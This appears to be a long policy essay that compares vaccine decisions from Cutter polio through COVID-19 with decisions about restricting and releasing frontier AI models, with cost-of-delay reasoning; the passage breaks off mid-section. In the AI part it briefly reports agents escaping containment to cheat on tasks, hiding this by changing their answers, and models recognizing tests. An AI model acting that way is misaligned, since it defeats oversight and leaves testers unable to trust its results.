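### Paying for factories or promising to buy doses

Economists call it push funding when a government pays for a factory whether or not the vaccine works, and pull funding when it promises a high price for doses of any vaccine that succeeds. Ahuja and colleagues compare the two with an example. Two companies can each build a factory for $4 per dose of capacity, but one vaccine has a 20 percent chance of success and the other 5 percent. To break even on average, the first company needs a price of $20 a dose and the second needs $80.

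If the government cannot tell which company has the better vaccine, it has to offer both companies $80 a dose. If each factory can make 100 million doses, paying for both factories costs $800 million. The promise to buy costs $2 billion on average, because the company with the better vaccine earns four times what it needed.

Promising to buy has advantages, however. The government pays nothing for failures, and companies with hopeless vaccines stay away. A company that is spending public money has less reason to economize or to stop a project that is going badly. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay 85 percent of the cost of capacity up front and offer a bonus for doses delivered in the first few months. They put the expected cost of a worldwide program on these terms at $350 billion. With a smaller up-front share the cost rises to $418 billion, because the bonus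 has to be large enough to attract even the company least likely to succeed. (The paper gives the smaller share as 60 percent, but its figures fit 70 percent.)

Ahuja and colleagues also advised governments to buy production capacity instead of a number of doses. A company that owes 100 million doses can fill its orders slowly on a small line, and a country that pays to move up the queue pushes others back. If the country pays for a new line instead, it gets its doses first, and the line can then supply everyone else. This works only if builders can get the equipment they need. If the world has a fixed number of bioreactors, the tanks in which manufacturers grow cells, countries will compete for those. The researchers therefore want governments to stockpile such equipment, or pay for extra capacity to make it, before a pandemic.

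### Operation Warp Speed and Europe's purchases

The US government announced its program, Operation Warp Speed, on May 15, 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) reports that at least $20 billion had been committed by March 2021. Awards made before July 2020 mostly paid for development and trials, and later ones paid for production and doses.

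Pfizer took no development money. In July 2020 it agreed to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each, which the government would pay for on delivery, and only if the FDA had authorized the vaccine. The government could pay the other five companies as they met milestones, even before authorization. Moderna, for example, got $430 million in April for trials and other development. In August it won a contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each, plus $3 a dose if it had authorization by the end of January. The five companies also let officials into their factories, so the government could see production problems there but not at Pfizer.

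Money alone could not get factories all the materials and workers they needed. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic. Officials used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers ahead of other customers on 18 supply contracts, helped foreign engineers get visas, and asked the military to lend 16 people for quality control at two plants. Even so, GAO reported that companies had released only 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021. By March 27, about 92 million Americans, or 28 percent, had received at least one dose.

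Ahuja and colleagues estimated that if companies had waited for approval before building capacity, the United States would have had enough vaccine for 70 percent of its people by October 2021. They estimated that the capacity companies actually built before approval would move that date up to July, and that the recommended amount would have moved it up to March. For the whole world, the corresponding dates were September 2022, June 2022 and October 2021.

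These dates account only for supply. American vaccinations peaked in April 2021 and then fell because fewer people wanted a dose, so more factories would have helped Americans mainly in the first four months. The shortage lasted much longer elsewhere, and many poorer countries had vaccinated fewer than 5 percent of their people by the end of the year.

Pfizer was first to win authorization, and it did so without government money for its factories. This is weak evidence that such money was unnecessary, because Pfizer could afford to lose its investment and had a guaranteed order, whereas Moderna had never sold a product. Pfizer also delivered only half the doses it had projected for 2020, and it argued that earlier investment in its supply chain could have let it expand sooner.

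The European Union bought later and concentrated more on price. The European Commission negotiated for all 27 member countries, which kept them from bidding against one another. A price list that a Belgian minister posted online and then deleted showed AstraZeneca's vaccine at €1.78 a dose, about half the US price. But the EU signed its contract with Pfizer only in November 2020, four months after the United States. By its deadline, AstraZeneca had delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it owed. The EU sued for €10 per dose for each day of delay, but Athey and colleagues recount that the judge relaxed the deadlines and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total.

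By late March 2021, only about 10 percent of people in the EU had received a first dose. The EU overtook the United States that summer, so its slow start delayed vaccinations by several months, during a severe wave of infections. Buying earlier would not have prevented the whole delay, because part of AstraZeneca's shortfall came from unexpectedly low output at a plant in Belgium.

### Contamination at Emergent BioSolutions

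Emergent BioSolutions, which makes vaccines for other companies, produced the main ingredient of both the AstraZeneca and the Johnson & Johnson vaccines at one factory in Baltimore. In March 2021, checks showed that an ingredient of AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, enough for up to 15 million doses. The FDA stopped production there in April. A staff report for the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis later found that poor quality control led to the destruction of about 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021, and nearly 400 million in all. Emergent disputed the larger figure, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

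No contaminated doses reached the public, McKnight's Senior Living reported. The FDA had not yet cleared the factory to supply vaccine, and building at risk did not exempt it from inspection. Emergent had received $330 million by the time the government ended its contract in 2021, according to AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*. That is a small part of a $20 billion program, and the lost doses mattered more than the money because much of the world was short of vaccine.

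Rushing was part of the cause. The government hired Emergent despite its history of serious deficiencies, and the factory relied on inexperienced staff who often left. Good Morning America reported that executives had privately raised urgent concerns about quality before production began. The subcommittee's Democratic leaders had a political interest in faulting a contract from the Trump administration, but the problems continued after the first rush, when the factory restarted in the summer of 2021. Inspectors found quality problems with another 135 million doses made between August 2021 and February 2022. The subcommittee's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) puts the total loss at 525 million doses.

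The model Ahuja and colleagues used accounts for the risk that two vaccines fail together because they share a technology, but not the risk that they fail together because they share a factory. GAO lists Emergent as the only maker of the main ingredient for AstraZeneca's US supply, and Johnson & Johnson's second American supplier had not yet started production. Separate factories would have protected against this second risk, but each would have needed trained managers and technicians, who were already scarce.

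### Making the doses go further

Health officials can also protect more people with the doses they have. On December 30, 2020, Britain decided to give second doses up to 12 weeks after the first, instead of three or four weeks, so that more people could get a first dose quickly. Suppose a country has 10 million doses, and two doses protect 95 percent of the people who get them. It can give both doses to 5 million people and protect 4.75 million of them, or give one dose each to 10 million. The second plan protects more people if a single dose works in more than 47.5 percent of them.

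Experts disagreed about whether a single dose was that good. Pfizer's trial had found 52 percent efficacy between the first and second doses, but that figure included cases from the days before the vaccine could take effect. Britain's vaccine advisers left out the first two weeks and calculated about 90 percent. Pfizer objected that it had no data on protection from a single dose beyond 21 days. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, said it was unfair to cancel second appointments for elderly patients who had been promised them. Some virologists feared that the virus could evolve resistance in millions of half-protected people. On January 4, the FDA called such changes to the dosing schedule "premature and not rooted solidly in the available evidence."

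The policy worked well. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that it averted about 10,000 deaths in England by September 2021, compared with a three-week gap between doses. The estimate comes from a model and depends on assumptions about how the epidemic would otherwise have gone. Later studies removed much of the doubt about protection. AstraZeneca's vaccine was more effective with a 12-week gap than with a gap of less than six weeks, and older people given Pfizer's vaccine produced more antibodies after the longer gap. The variants that later dominated, delta and omicron, first appeared in other countries.

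British officials had also kept the option of changing the gap between doses. A single dose gave much weaker protection against the delta variant, about 33 percent against symptomatic illness, so in May 2021 they shortened the gap to eight weeks for people over 50 and others at high risk.

Smaller doses could also have stretched supply. During yellow fever outbreaks in Africa between 2016 and 2018, the World Health Organization recommended one-fifth doses when vaccine ran short. For COVID-19, Athey and colleagues describe a model in which half doses that were 80 percent as effective as full ones averted a third more deaths, because twice as many people could have them. The advantage disappeared only when half doses were 40 percent as effective. In early trials, lower doses of some vaccines had produced strong immune responses, but no large trial had shown that they prevented disease. The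 FDA also rejected half doses in its January statement.

Athey and colleagues think the right response to that doubt was to run the trials, which typically cost millions or tens of millions of dollars. Companies had little reason to run them, because they would sell less vaccine per person if a smaller dose worked, and a disappointing result could damage confidence in a product that already worked. A government could instead have started with a limited rollout of the smaller dose and offered those who received it a full dose if it proved too weak.

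### Ready capacity in 2026

Demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell before companies could use much of the new capacity. Athey and colleagues note that by 2022 the first factory in Africa to make the vaccines had no orders. In 2024 Moderna shelved plans for a plant in Kenya, also for lack of demand. A company that keeps a production line idle for the next pandemic pays for it every year and cannot expect to charge enough during the pandemic to recover the cost, so governments have to pay if they want the capacity to exist.

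Athey and colleagues cite an estimate that spending $60 billion on factories and supplies, then $2.2 billion a year, would bring average net benefits of $28 billion a year. Some governments have started on a much smaller scale. In 2023 the EU agreed to pay up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses, or about €0.50 a dose. Britain signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna for a plant at Harwell that could make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic.

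In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Britain authorized a COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was released. Pfizer's efficacy trial alone took 105 days to produce its first result, so the goal cannot be met unless researchers have prototype vaccines prepared and regulators accept evidence from immune responses. Meeting it also requires factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Factories that make mRNA vaccines are well suited to this because they can make a different vaccine by much the same process once they have new genetic instructions.

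The United States has since reduced its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 the health department canceled Moderna's contract to develop a bird flu vaccine. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, though it let some late-stage contracts finish. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the department would favor other technologies, including vaccines made from whole viruses. The main benefit of the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines was preventing severe illness and death, although their protection against infection faded within months.

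A government can reasonably support whole-virus vaccines as well, since they may succeed where mRNA fails. But dropping mRNA makes the country depend on fewer technologies and gives up the one used in the two fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Private investment may not fill the gap. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, citing opposition from US officials.

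## Telling when speed has become unsafe

Giving people a product early puts their health at risk, whereas building a factory early risks only money. In 1955, 1976 and 2020, US officials moved fast and skipped a check that would have taken little time or money. In 2021, European and American regulators instead had to decide whether to stop using COVID-19 vaccines that protected most people well but might, very rarely, kill.

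### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. Before the 1954 field trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the federal government each tested every lot for live virus. Four early lots failed, and the organizers delayed the trial by four weeks.

On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that the polio vaccine worked. The government licensed six companies the same day and released 13 lots within two days. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), officials now cleared most lots by reading the manufacturer's records. They ran their own cell culture tests on only about half of the lots and finished monkey tests on six.

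The records also left out the lots that companies had thrown away, since companies only had to describe those they wanted to sell. Suppose a test catches four out of five contaminated lots. If a factory contaminates one lot in three, about 9 percent of the lots that pass will contain live virus, compared with 0.2 percent if it contaminates one in a hundred. The records of the passing lots would look the same in both cases. Only the records of the discarded lots would show which factory was dangerous, and asking for them would have taken almost no time.

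The first report of polio in a vaccinated child came on April 25, 1955. Two days later, with six cases known, the Surgeon General asked Cutter Laboratories in California to recall its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour. By then about 400,000 people had received the vaccine. In *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall counted 204 polio cases linked to the vaccine, 79 in vaccinated people and the rest in their families and neighbors. Eleven people died. In *Polio*, Emrich and Richter (2021) explain that debris from the cells used to grow the virus had shielded some of it from the formaldehyde meant to kill it, leaving live virus in 120,000 doses.

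Some polio cases would have occurred anyway, so investigators compared the number with earlier years. Among schoolchildren who got Cutter's vaccine, they expected 5 cases and found 35. For Eli Lilly's vaccine, they expected 24 and found 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Paralysis began in the injected limb in 43 of 55 Cutter cases, but in only 1 of 10 Lilly cases.

There had been warnings. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes Swedish research showing that Salk's method did not reliably kill the virus. According to Infinite Women's short biography *Bernice Eddy*, Eddy, a government scientist, found in 1954 that three of six Cutter samples paralyzed monkeys, but her supervisor never told the licensing committee.

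At first the government let the other companies' vaccines stay in use. It suspended the whole program on May 7, after manufacturers disclosed their failed lots and it became clear that live virus had often survived at other factories too. Inspectors then went from factory to factory, and the first of the vaccines returned to use six days later.

Even a justified suspension did harm, because the vaccine worked. In upstate New York that summer and fall, 4 in 100,000 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio, compared with 21 in 100,000 unvaccinated children. The children were not assigned at random, but if the difference roughly reflects the vaccine's effect, there were about 17 extra cases of paralysis for every 100,000 children who missed the vaccine. Cutter's vaccine led to about 39 cases per 100,000 recipients, including cases among people the recipients infected.

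### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen men fell ill, one of them died, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected hundreds more. It resembled the virus thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity. By March, health officials had found no spread beyond the base.

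Advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) met on March 10. Most put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not share these figures with one another. They agreed that companies should start making vaccine. Manufacturers grew it in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, after which they could not resume production for months.

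Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but nobody answered him. Three days later, CDC director David Sencer completed a memo that called for a single "go or no go" decision on both making the vaccine and giving it to 213 million people. Only the decision to manufacture was due within about two weeks. Injections could not begin before the summer, so the government had months to decide whether to vaccinate. President Ford approved the whole plan that month.

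Sencer's staff had considered storing the vaccine but rejected the idea because protection takes about two weeks to develop, and air travelers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Decades later, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who attended the March 10 meeting, defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

Storing the vaccine would have led to more deaths in a pandemic, but the expected number depended on when officials made the choice. Suppose that vaccinating everyone in advance would save 20,000 more lives in a pandemic than waiting for a second outbreak. If the chance of a pandemic is 10 percent in March, storing the vaccine adds 2,000 expected deaths. If no second outbreak has appeared by October and the chance has dropped to 0.5 percent, storing it adds 100. Officials who decide everything in March have to use the first figure. If they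 order the vaccine in March but wait until October to choose between storing it and vaccinating everyone, they can use the lower figure if no outbreak has appeared by then.

Vaccination began on October 1, although there had been no second outbreak, and 45 million people got the vaccine in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). In November, doctors began reporting cases among vaccinated people of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes early data suggesting that the syndrome was about seven times as common among the vaccinated. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people, which implies roughly 450 cases. The government stopped the program on December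 16, and the pandemic never came.

Sencer and Millar, who had run the program, argue that if the virus had been spreading, the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed this risk. They also think it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. That is a good defense of making the vaccine, which was expected to cost $100 million, but a weaker one of injecting tens of millions of people against a virus that had apparently disappeared. Harvey Fineberg, who later studied the decision, told WNYC Studios that producing the vaccine was a kind of insurance, and that officials had failed to separate the decision to produce it from the decision to immunize everyone.

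Officials could have made the vaccine, prepared the clinics and agreed to start vaccinating if a second outbreak of a given size occurred. Some skeptical health officials later said they could have finished vaccinating within two months of such an outbreak. That might have been too slow in a fast-moving pandemic, but a visible threat would have made people more willing to get vaccinated.

Waiting without making any vaccine would have been a different mistake. In 1976, the World Health Organization recommended a "wait and see" policy, partly because many countries could not make enough vaccine. *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010) argues that this policy relied on uneven surveillance and would have repeated the experience of 1957 and 1968, when vaccine came too late for most people.

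American officials split the vaccine decision into steps when another swine-origin flu appeared in 2009. By May they had begun buying the vaccine's bulk ingredient for a stockpile. They planned to decide in June whether to buy enough for mass vaccination, and in September whether to start filling vials.

### Hydroxychloroquine, 2020

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for emergency use in some people hospitalized with COVID-19. *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* quotes the agency's description of the evidence as "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data." The drug had acted against the virus in laboratory dishes, and some doctors thought it had helped their patients. On April 24 the FDA warned that the drug could cause dangerous heart rhythms, and on June 15, after 79 days, it revoked the authorization.

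The FDA allowed hydroxychloroquine to be used without a randomized trial to check whether it worked. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which soon found that dexamethasone saved lives, also tested hydroxychloroquine and found by June that it did not reduce deaths. The FDA could have limited the drug to trials like this one, where some patients would still have received it.

The authorization caused only part of the drug's use, because doctors could already prescribe it. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* cites a group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York City in March and April, 59 percent of whom received the drug. Those roughly 800 people would have been enough for a substantial trial if doctors had assigned treatment at random.

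*FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* defends the authorization. It argues that doctors already knew the drug's side effects, that patients had no approved alternative, and that wide use produced data. The first two points have some force, but the third is weak because doctors choose whom to treat, and the patients they treat may be sicker or healthier than those they don't. Researchers had plenty of such data in the spring of 2020, but the results were inconsistent, and it took large randomized trials to settle the question.

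### The vaccine pauses of 2021

By March 10, 2021, about 5 million people in the European Economic Area had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and regulators had received 30 reports of blood clots among them. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 European Union countries that had suspended the vaccine by March 16. Two days later, the European Medicines Agency said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it after a pause of about a week. Denmark and Norway did not resume, and Sweden, Finland and Iceland resumed only for older people.

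The agency had said that clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population, which was true of clots overall. But regulators later linked the vaccine to a very rare and dangerous combination of clots and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. This increase was too small to show up in a count of all clots. Similarly, a count of all polio cases in 1955 would have been less informative than a count of those that began in the injected limb. Twelve of 28 European countries restricted the vaccine in younger people from April onward.

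The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses a similar technology, on April 13. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* reports that six recently vaccinated people had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine. When the pause ended ten days later, officials had confirmed 15 cases of clots with low platelets among about 8 million recipients. All 15 patients were women, and most were under 50. The known rate had risen from about 0.9 to 1.9 per million because doctors now knew what to look for. Doctors also learned not to treat these patients with heparin, the usual drug for clots, because it could worsen their condition.

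Whether a person should have taken one of these vaccines depended on their age, how much virus was circulating and how soon another vaccine would be available. Suppose people can have the AstraZeneca vaccine now or wait two months for a different one. Suppose also that infection kills 1 in 10,000 people aged 25, 1 in 1,000 aged 45 and 1 in 100 aged 65. Finally, assume the vaccine prevents 80 percent of these deaths but causes fatal clots in 4 per million recipients at the two younger ages and 2 per million at 65. These round numbers were chosen to be realistic. The table shows deaths per million people.

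| Age | Deaths from clots | COVID-19 deaths prevented if 1% catch the virus in two months | If 10% catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 45 | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| 65 | 2 | 80 | 800 |

A 65-year-old should take the vaccine at either level of infection. A 25-year-old should wait if infections are low and take it if they are high. At that age, the benefit starts to outweigh the risk when about 5 percent of people are likely to catch the virus in the two months. Counting only deaths understates the value of the vaccine, which also prevents severe illness and some transmission. But someone who can get another vaccine at once has no reason to take this one. A country with few infections and plenty of other vaccines could therefore reasonably stop using AstraZeneca's, but a country in the middle of a wave with no other vaccine could not.

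By the same figures, delaying protection by a week for a million 65-year-olds leads to about 9 extra deaths when infections are low and about 90 when they are high, while vaccinating them would cause 2 deaths from clots. Governments could have kept vaccinating older people during the review and paused only for the young, as some countries did afterward. In March, however, they did not yet know how the risk varied with age or whether the first reports showed its full size. That uncertainty justified a review and a few days' pause for people at low risk from COVID-19, but it was a poor reason to stop vaccinating people in their seventies, because the clot risk would have had to be dozens of times higher to outweigh the benefit.

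### Does visible caution protect trust?

Officials often defend a pause by arguing that people will trust a system that visibly takes safety seriously. Critics of the European suspensions argued that pausing would instead frighten people away from vaccines.

*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared changes in uptake between 19 countries that paused the vaccine and 9 that did not, allowing for differences in vaccine supply. After the pause, the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower than expected in the countries that paused, and the share with two doses was 1.49 points lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

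This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. The published figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 points in first doses to a rise of about 5. In the model of earlier COVID-19 vaccination, a lasting 5 percent drop in demand cancelled nearly all the benefit of a 30-day head start in the United States, so the study can't rule out an effect large enough to matter. People in the nine other countries also heard about the suspensions, and any loss of confidence there would hide part of the effect. Supply was also short, so when one person refused a dose, someone else may have got it sooner.

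Public opinion of AstraZeneca's vaccine did change. A poll of about 8,000 people during the week of the suspensions found that people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to consider it unsafe than safe. According to *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, an Italian study found that people switched to Pfizer's vaccine, which does little harm if there is enough of it.

American surveys are mixed on whether the Johnson & Johnson pause made people more hesitant to get vaccinated. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* found that the share of unvaccinated adults who were hesitant rose before and during the pause, then leveled off, and concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. That share would probably have risen anyway, because willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the unvaccinated group. How people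 reacted depended on whether they already trusted health authorities, and those put off by the pause became less willing to take any COVID-19 vaccine, not just Johnson & Johnson's.

The 1976 program also shows that polls can be a poor guide to what people will do. On October 11, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after vaccination, and nine states suspended their programs. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, and states soon began lifting the suspensions. The share of people who told pollsters they intended to get vaccinated fell, but weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million in the week of the deaths to 6.4 million in the second week of November, as more states got their programs running.

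There is little evidence that a short, well-explained pause does lasting damage or that it increases trust. Hiding a problem is a greater risk. Dhawan and colleagues write that a second company, Wyeth, was responsible for 37 polio cases in 1955 and that the report on them stayed confidential. Jain and Lorgelly conclude that regulators should be wary of skipping a normal safety investigation just to protect public confidence. By the same reasoning, regulators should not stop a useful vaccine just to look careful.

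### Signs of haste, and of a pause that has gone on too long

An outsider who cannot judge the science can still ask officials what result would make them stop. Sencer's plan did not specify one, so when Guillain-Barré cases appeared, officials had to decide under pressure how many were too many. Similarly, the FDA's March 2020 antibody test policy set no deadline for applications.

Monitoring should be ready before release. The government created its polio surveillance unit on April 28, 1955, the day after the Cutter recall. Monitoring was much better in 1976, and it detected a side effect too rare for any trial to find. But officials had not told the public how many vaccinated people would die by coincidence. After the Pittsburgh deaths, a CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If the agency had published that figure in September,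 people would have found it harder to mistake three deaths for a pattern.

Another warning sign is a forecast that becomes more certain without new evidence. On March 10, 1976, most of the CDC's advisers thought a pandemic unlikely. Sencer's memo called it a "strong possibility." On March 15, the health secretary wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Nobody had found a new case in those five days. The memo set out four options, but described three of them in ways that made them easy to reject. When officials choose a policy first and look for support afterward, the record often contains only evidence for that policy. Reviewers can guard against this by asking about failed batches, abandoned trials and dissenting advice.

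Officials who order a pause should likewise be able to say what question they are trying to answer, when they expect an answer, what would let them resume, and how stopping helps. In March 2021, European investigators needed records of people already vaccinated, which they could have studied while vaccination continued. The American pause did more to produce information, because it alerted doctors to a condition they might otherwise have missed or treated wrongly. Once doctors had the warning and regulators knew which groups were at risk, there was little reason to keep the vaccine from everyone else.

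A pause can also cover too much. In December 1976 the government stopped all influenza vaccination, although its concern was the swine flu program. As a result, older and chronically ill people could not get vaccinated against the ordinary Victoria flu. The new health secretary allowed them a separate Victoria flu vaccine on February 7, more than seven weeks into the pause and well into the flu season.

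## Deciding which pandemic lessons carry over to AI

During the pandemic, excessive caution usually meant keeping a vaccine or test from people who could have used it. With AI, it can also mean waiting too long to restrict a model. Anyone applying the lessons of COVID-19 to AI therefore has to specify what a delay would hold back.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of frontier models that present unacceptable risks. He also asks the FDA to approve medicines faster, because AI may soon produce more good drugs than the agency can handle when a typical approval takes seven to eight years. It is consistent to want more caution with frontier models and less with medicines, because a bad drug harms the patients who take it until the regulator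 withdraws it, while a model that helps someone make a biological weapon can harm people who have never used the model.

### Restrictions and defenses

A restriction limits what an AI model does or who can use it. For example, a company might pause training, block certain requests, close accounts or decide not to publish a model's weights. A defense, such as a software patch or a stockpile of masks, limits the damage that a model or its users can do. Some defenses use AI, because a model that can help attackers find software flaws can also help engineers find them for repair.

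Delaying a needed restriction gives attackers more time with the model, and systems stay open to attack until the needed defenses are in place.

How much it helps to restrict access to an AI model depends on whom the restriction delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that it delays only people who can't get a similar model another way. A government or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have none of these options.

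In the paper's main example, sophisticated attackers need an average of 1.05 years to get an adequate substitute for the restricted model, and defenders need 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, attackers have a 61 percent chance of having one and defenders have a 50 percent chance. Publishing the model at the start would have raised both figures to 100 percent, so it would have helped defenders more than sophisticated attackers. It would also have helped opportunists, who could never have stolen or built such a model, and the harm from their misuse may outweigh the gain to defenders.

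These figures are illustrative, and the best policy depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model under the developer's control was best in 8 percent of combinations when the assumptions varied within narrow ranges, and in 32 percent when the ranges were wide. Commey's analysis is therefore more useful for identifying what officials should find out, such as how soon attackers could get a substitute, than for choosing a policy.

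### How an AI emergency differs from a pandemic

| Feature | COVID-19 | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring harm | Daily counts of cases and deaths, late and incomplete | No daily count, and victims may not notice an attack |
| Growth | Roughly exponential at first, with a doubling time researchers could estimate | Sudden jumps when a more capable model appears |
| Adversary | A virus that evolves but does not plan | People who look for ways around each defense, and models that may mislead testers |
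| Control of the countermeasure | Companies make it and regulators release it | AI companies control their models, and thousands of organizations have to install patches |
| Trials | Slow and expensive, but reliable | Quick for patches, very hard for rare disasters |
| Reversing a mistake | Officials can stop vaccination but cannot undo an injection | A provider can withdraw or restore a model it hosts, but nobody can recall published weights |

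To use the waiting rule, officials have to estimate c, the harm from each day of delay. In 2020, they could start from reported deaths and correct for the lag. In an AI emergency, they may have only a few known incidents and a company's opinion of how many others there are. They can still use the rule by checking whether the decision changes between high and low values of c.

The formula for a doubling epidemic has no good equivalent for AI. The computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, but no one can predict from this what the next model will be able to do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) note in *The Next Mythos Moments* that strong hacking abilities emerged when developers trained models to write software. They expect something similar in biology, where training a model to do useful research may also teach it to help design weapons.

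Evidence about AI also goes out of date sooner. Virus variants that weakened vaccine protection took months to spread, but attackers can start looking for a way around a safeguard on the day it appears. A model may also deceive its testers. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the United Nations that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had changed their answers to hide it (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). A good test result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognized the test.

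Some defenses are much easier to test than vaccines were. Engineers can attack a copy of their own system, install a patch and attack it again, often on the same day. This serves the same purpose as a human challenge trial without putting a volunteer at risk. But no comparable test can show that a model will never contribute to a disaster. Developers' tests can miss failures that appear only among millions of users, just as vaccine trials missed very rare side effects.

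The case for acting early is strongest when officials can reverse the action. They can almost entirely reverse a short restriction on a model that its developer hosts, although defenders do not get back the days they lost without it. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible.

### Irreversible losses

In the basic waiting rule, the worst result of a bad release is a limited loss, L. Suppose there is also a probability q that the release leads to a much larger loss, M, which nobody can reverse. If waiting T days would remove a share r of that risk, then waiting pays if:

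(1 − p)L + rqM > pcT

Suppose a developer could publish the weights of a model meant to help hospitals and power companies repair their software. The model has a 90 percent chance of working, in which case each day of delay would lead to 1,000 deaths. If it fails, releasing it would lead to 20,000 deaths. Under the basic rule, waiting for an answer is worthwhile only if it takes no more than about 2 days, so the developer should not wait for a 30-day safety study.

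Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone uses the published model to cause a disaster that kills 100 million people, and that the study would halve that risk. The study would then prevent 50,000 expected deaths from the disaster, and the longest worthwhile wait would rise from 2 days to 58. The developer should now wait for the study, even though the model will probably save lives and will almost certainly not cause a disaster. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster exceeds about 1 in 2,000.

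This argument works only if waiting reduces the risk. If the study could not detect the danger, r is zero and the longest worthwhile wait is again 2 days. Waiting also does little to reduce the risk if someone else is about to publish an equally dangerous model. If there is a 90 percent chance of that happening during the study, the study removes only 5 percent of the risk, and the longest worthwhile wait is about 8 days.

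Companies in a race have little reason to hold back alone. In economic theory, a firm should usually postpone an irreversible investment when its results are very uncertain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this advice can fail for AI. Suppose the first company to deploy earns $100 billion and the second earns $20 billion, while a catastrophe would cost each of them $50 billion, whoever caused it. The first company comes out $80 billion ahead of the second whether or not a catastrophe happens, so the shared danger slows neither of them. A rule that covers every company can reduce the risk more than one company's restraint can.

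The delay must also not create an irreversible risk of its own. If keeping the model from defenders for 30 days creates a 1-in-2,000 chance of an equally deadly attack, that risk cancels the benefit of the study. People who want to release a model quickly can therefore use the same argument as people who want to delay it.

Finally, someone has to estimate q, the chance of disaster, and the longest worthwhile wait depends heavily on that estimate. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the longest worthwhile wait is under 3 days. No one can tell from past disasters which figure is closer. Without some evidence, such as a test in which the model gives real help with a dangerous task, the argument could be used to justify blocking almost anything. The 1976 swine flu program showed how easily officials can come to treat a small probability as a high one without learning anything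 new.

### What slowing AI would cost

The most ambitious argument against delay rests on the number of people advanced AI might save. In 2023 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in *The costs of caution* that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. She argued that if AI could do the work of human scientists, the world could have hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers instead of tens of thousands. Piper objected to people who argued for caution as if AI offered only toys, but she still wanted to slow down because she thought the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe was too high.

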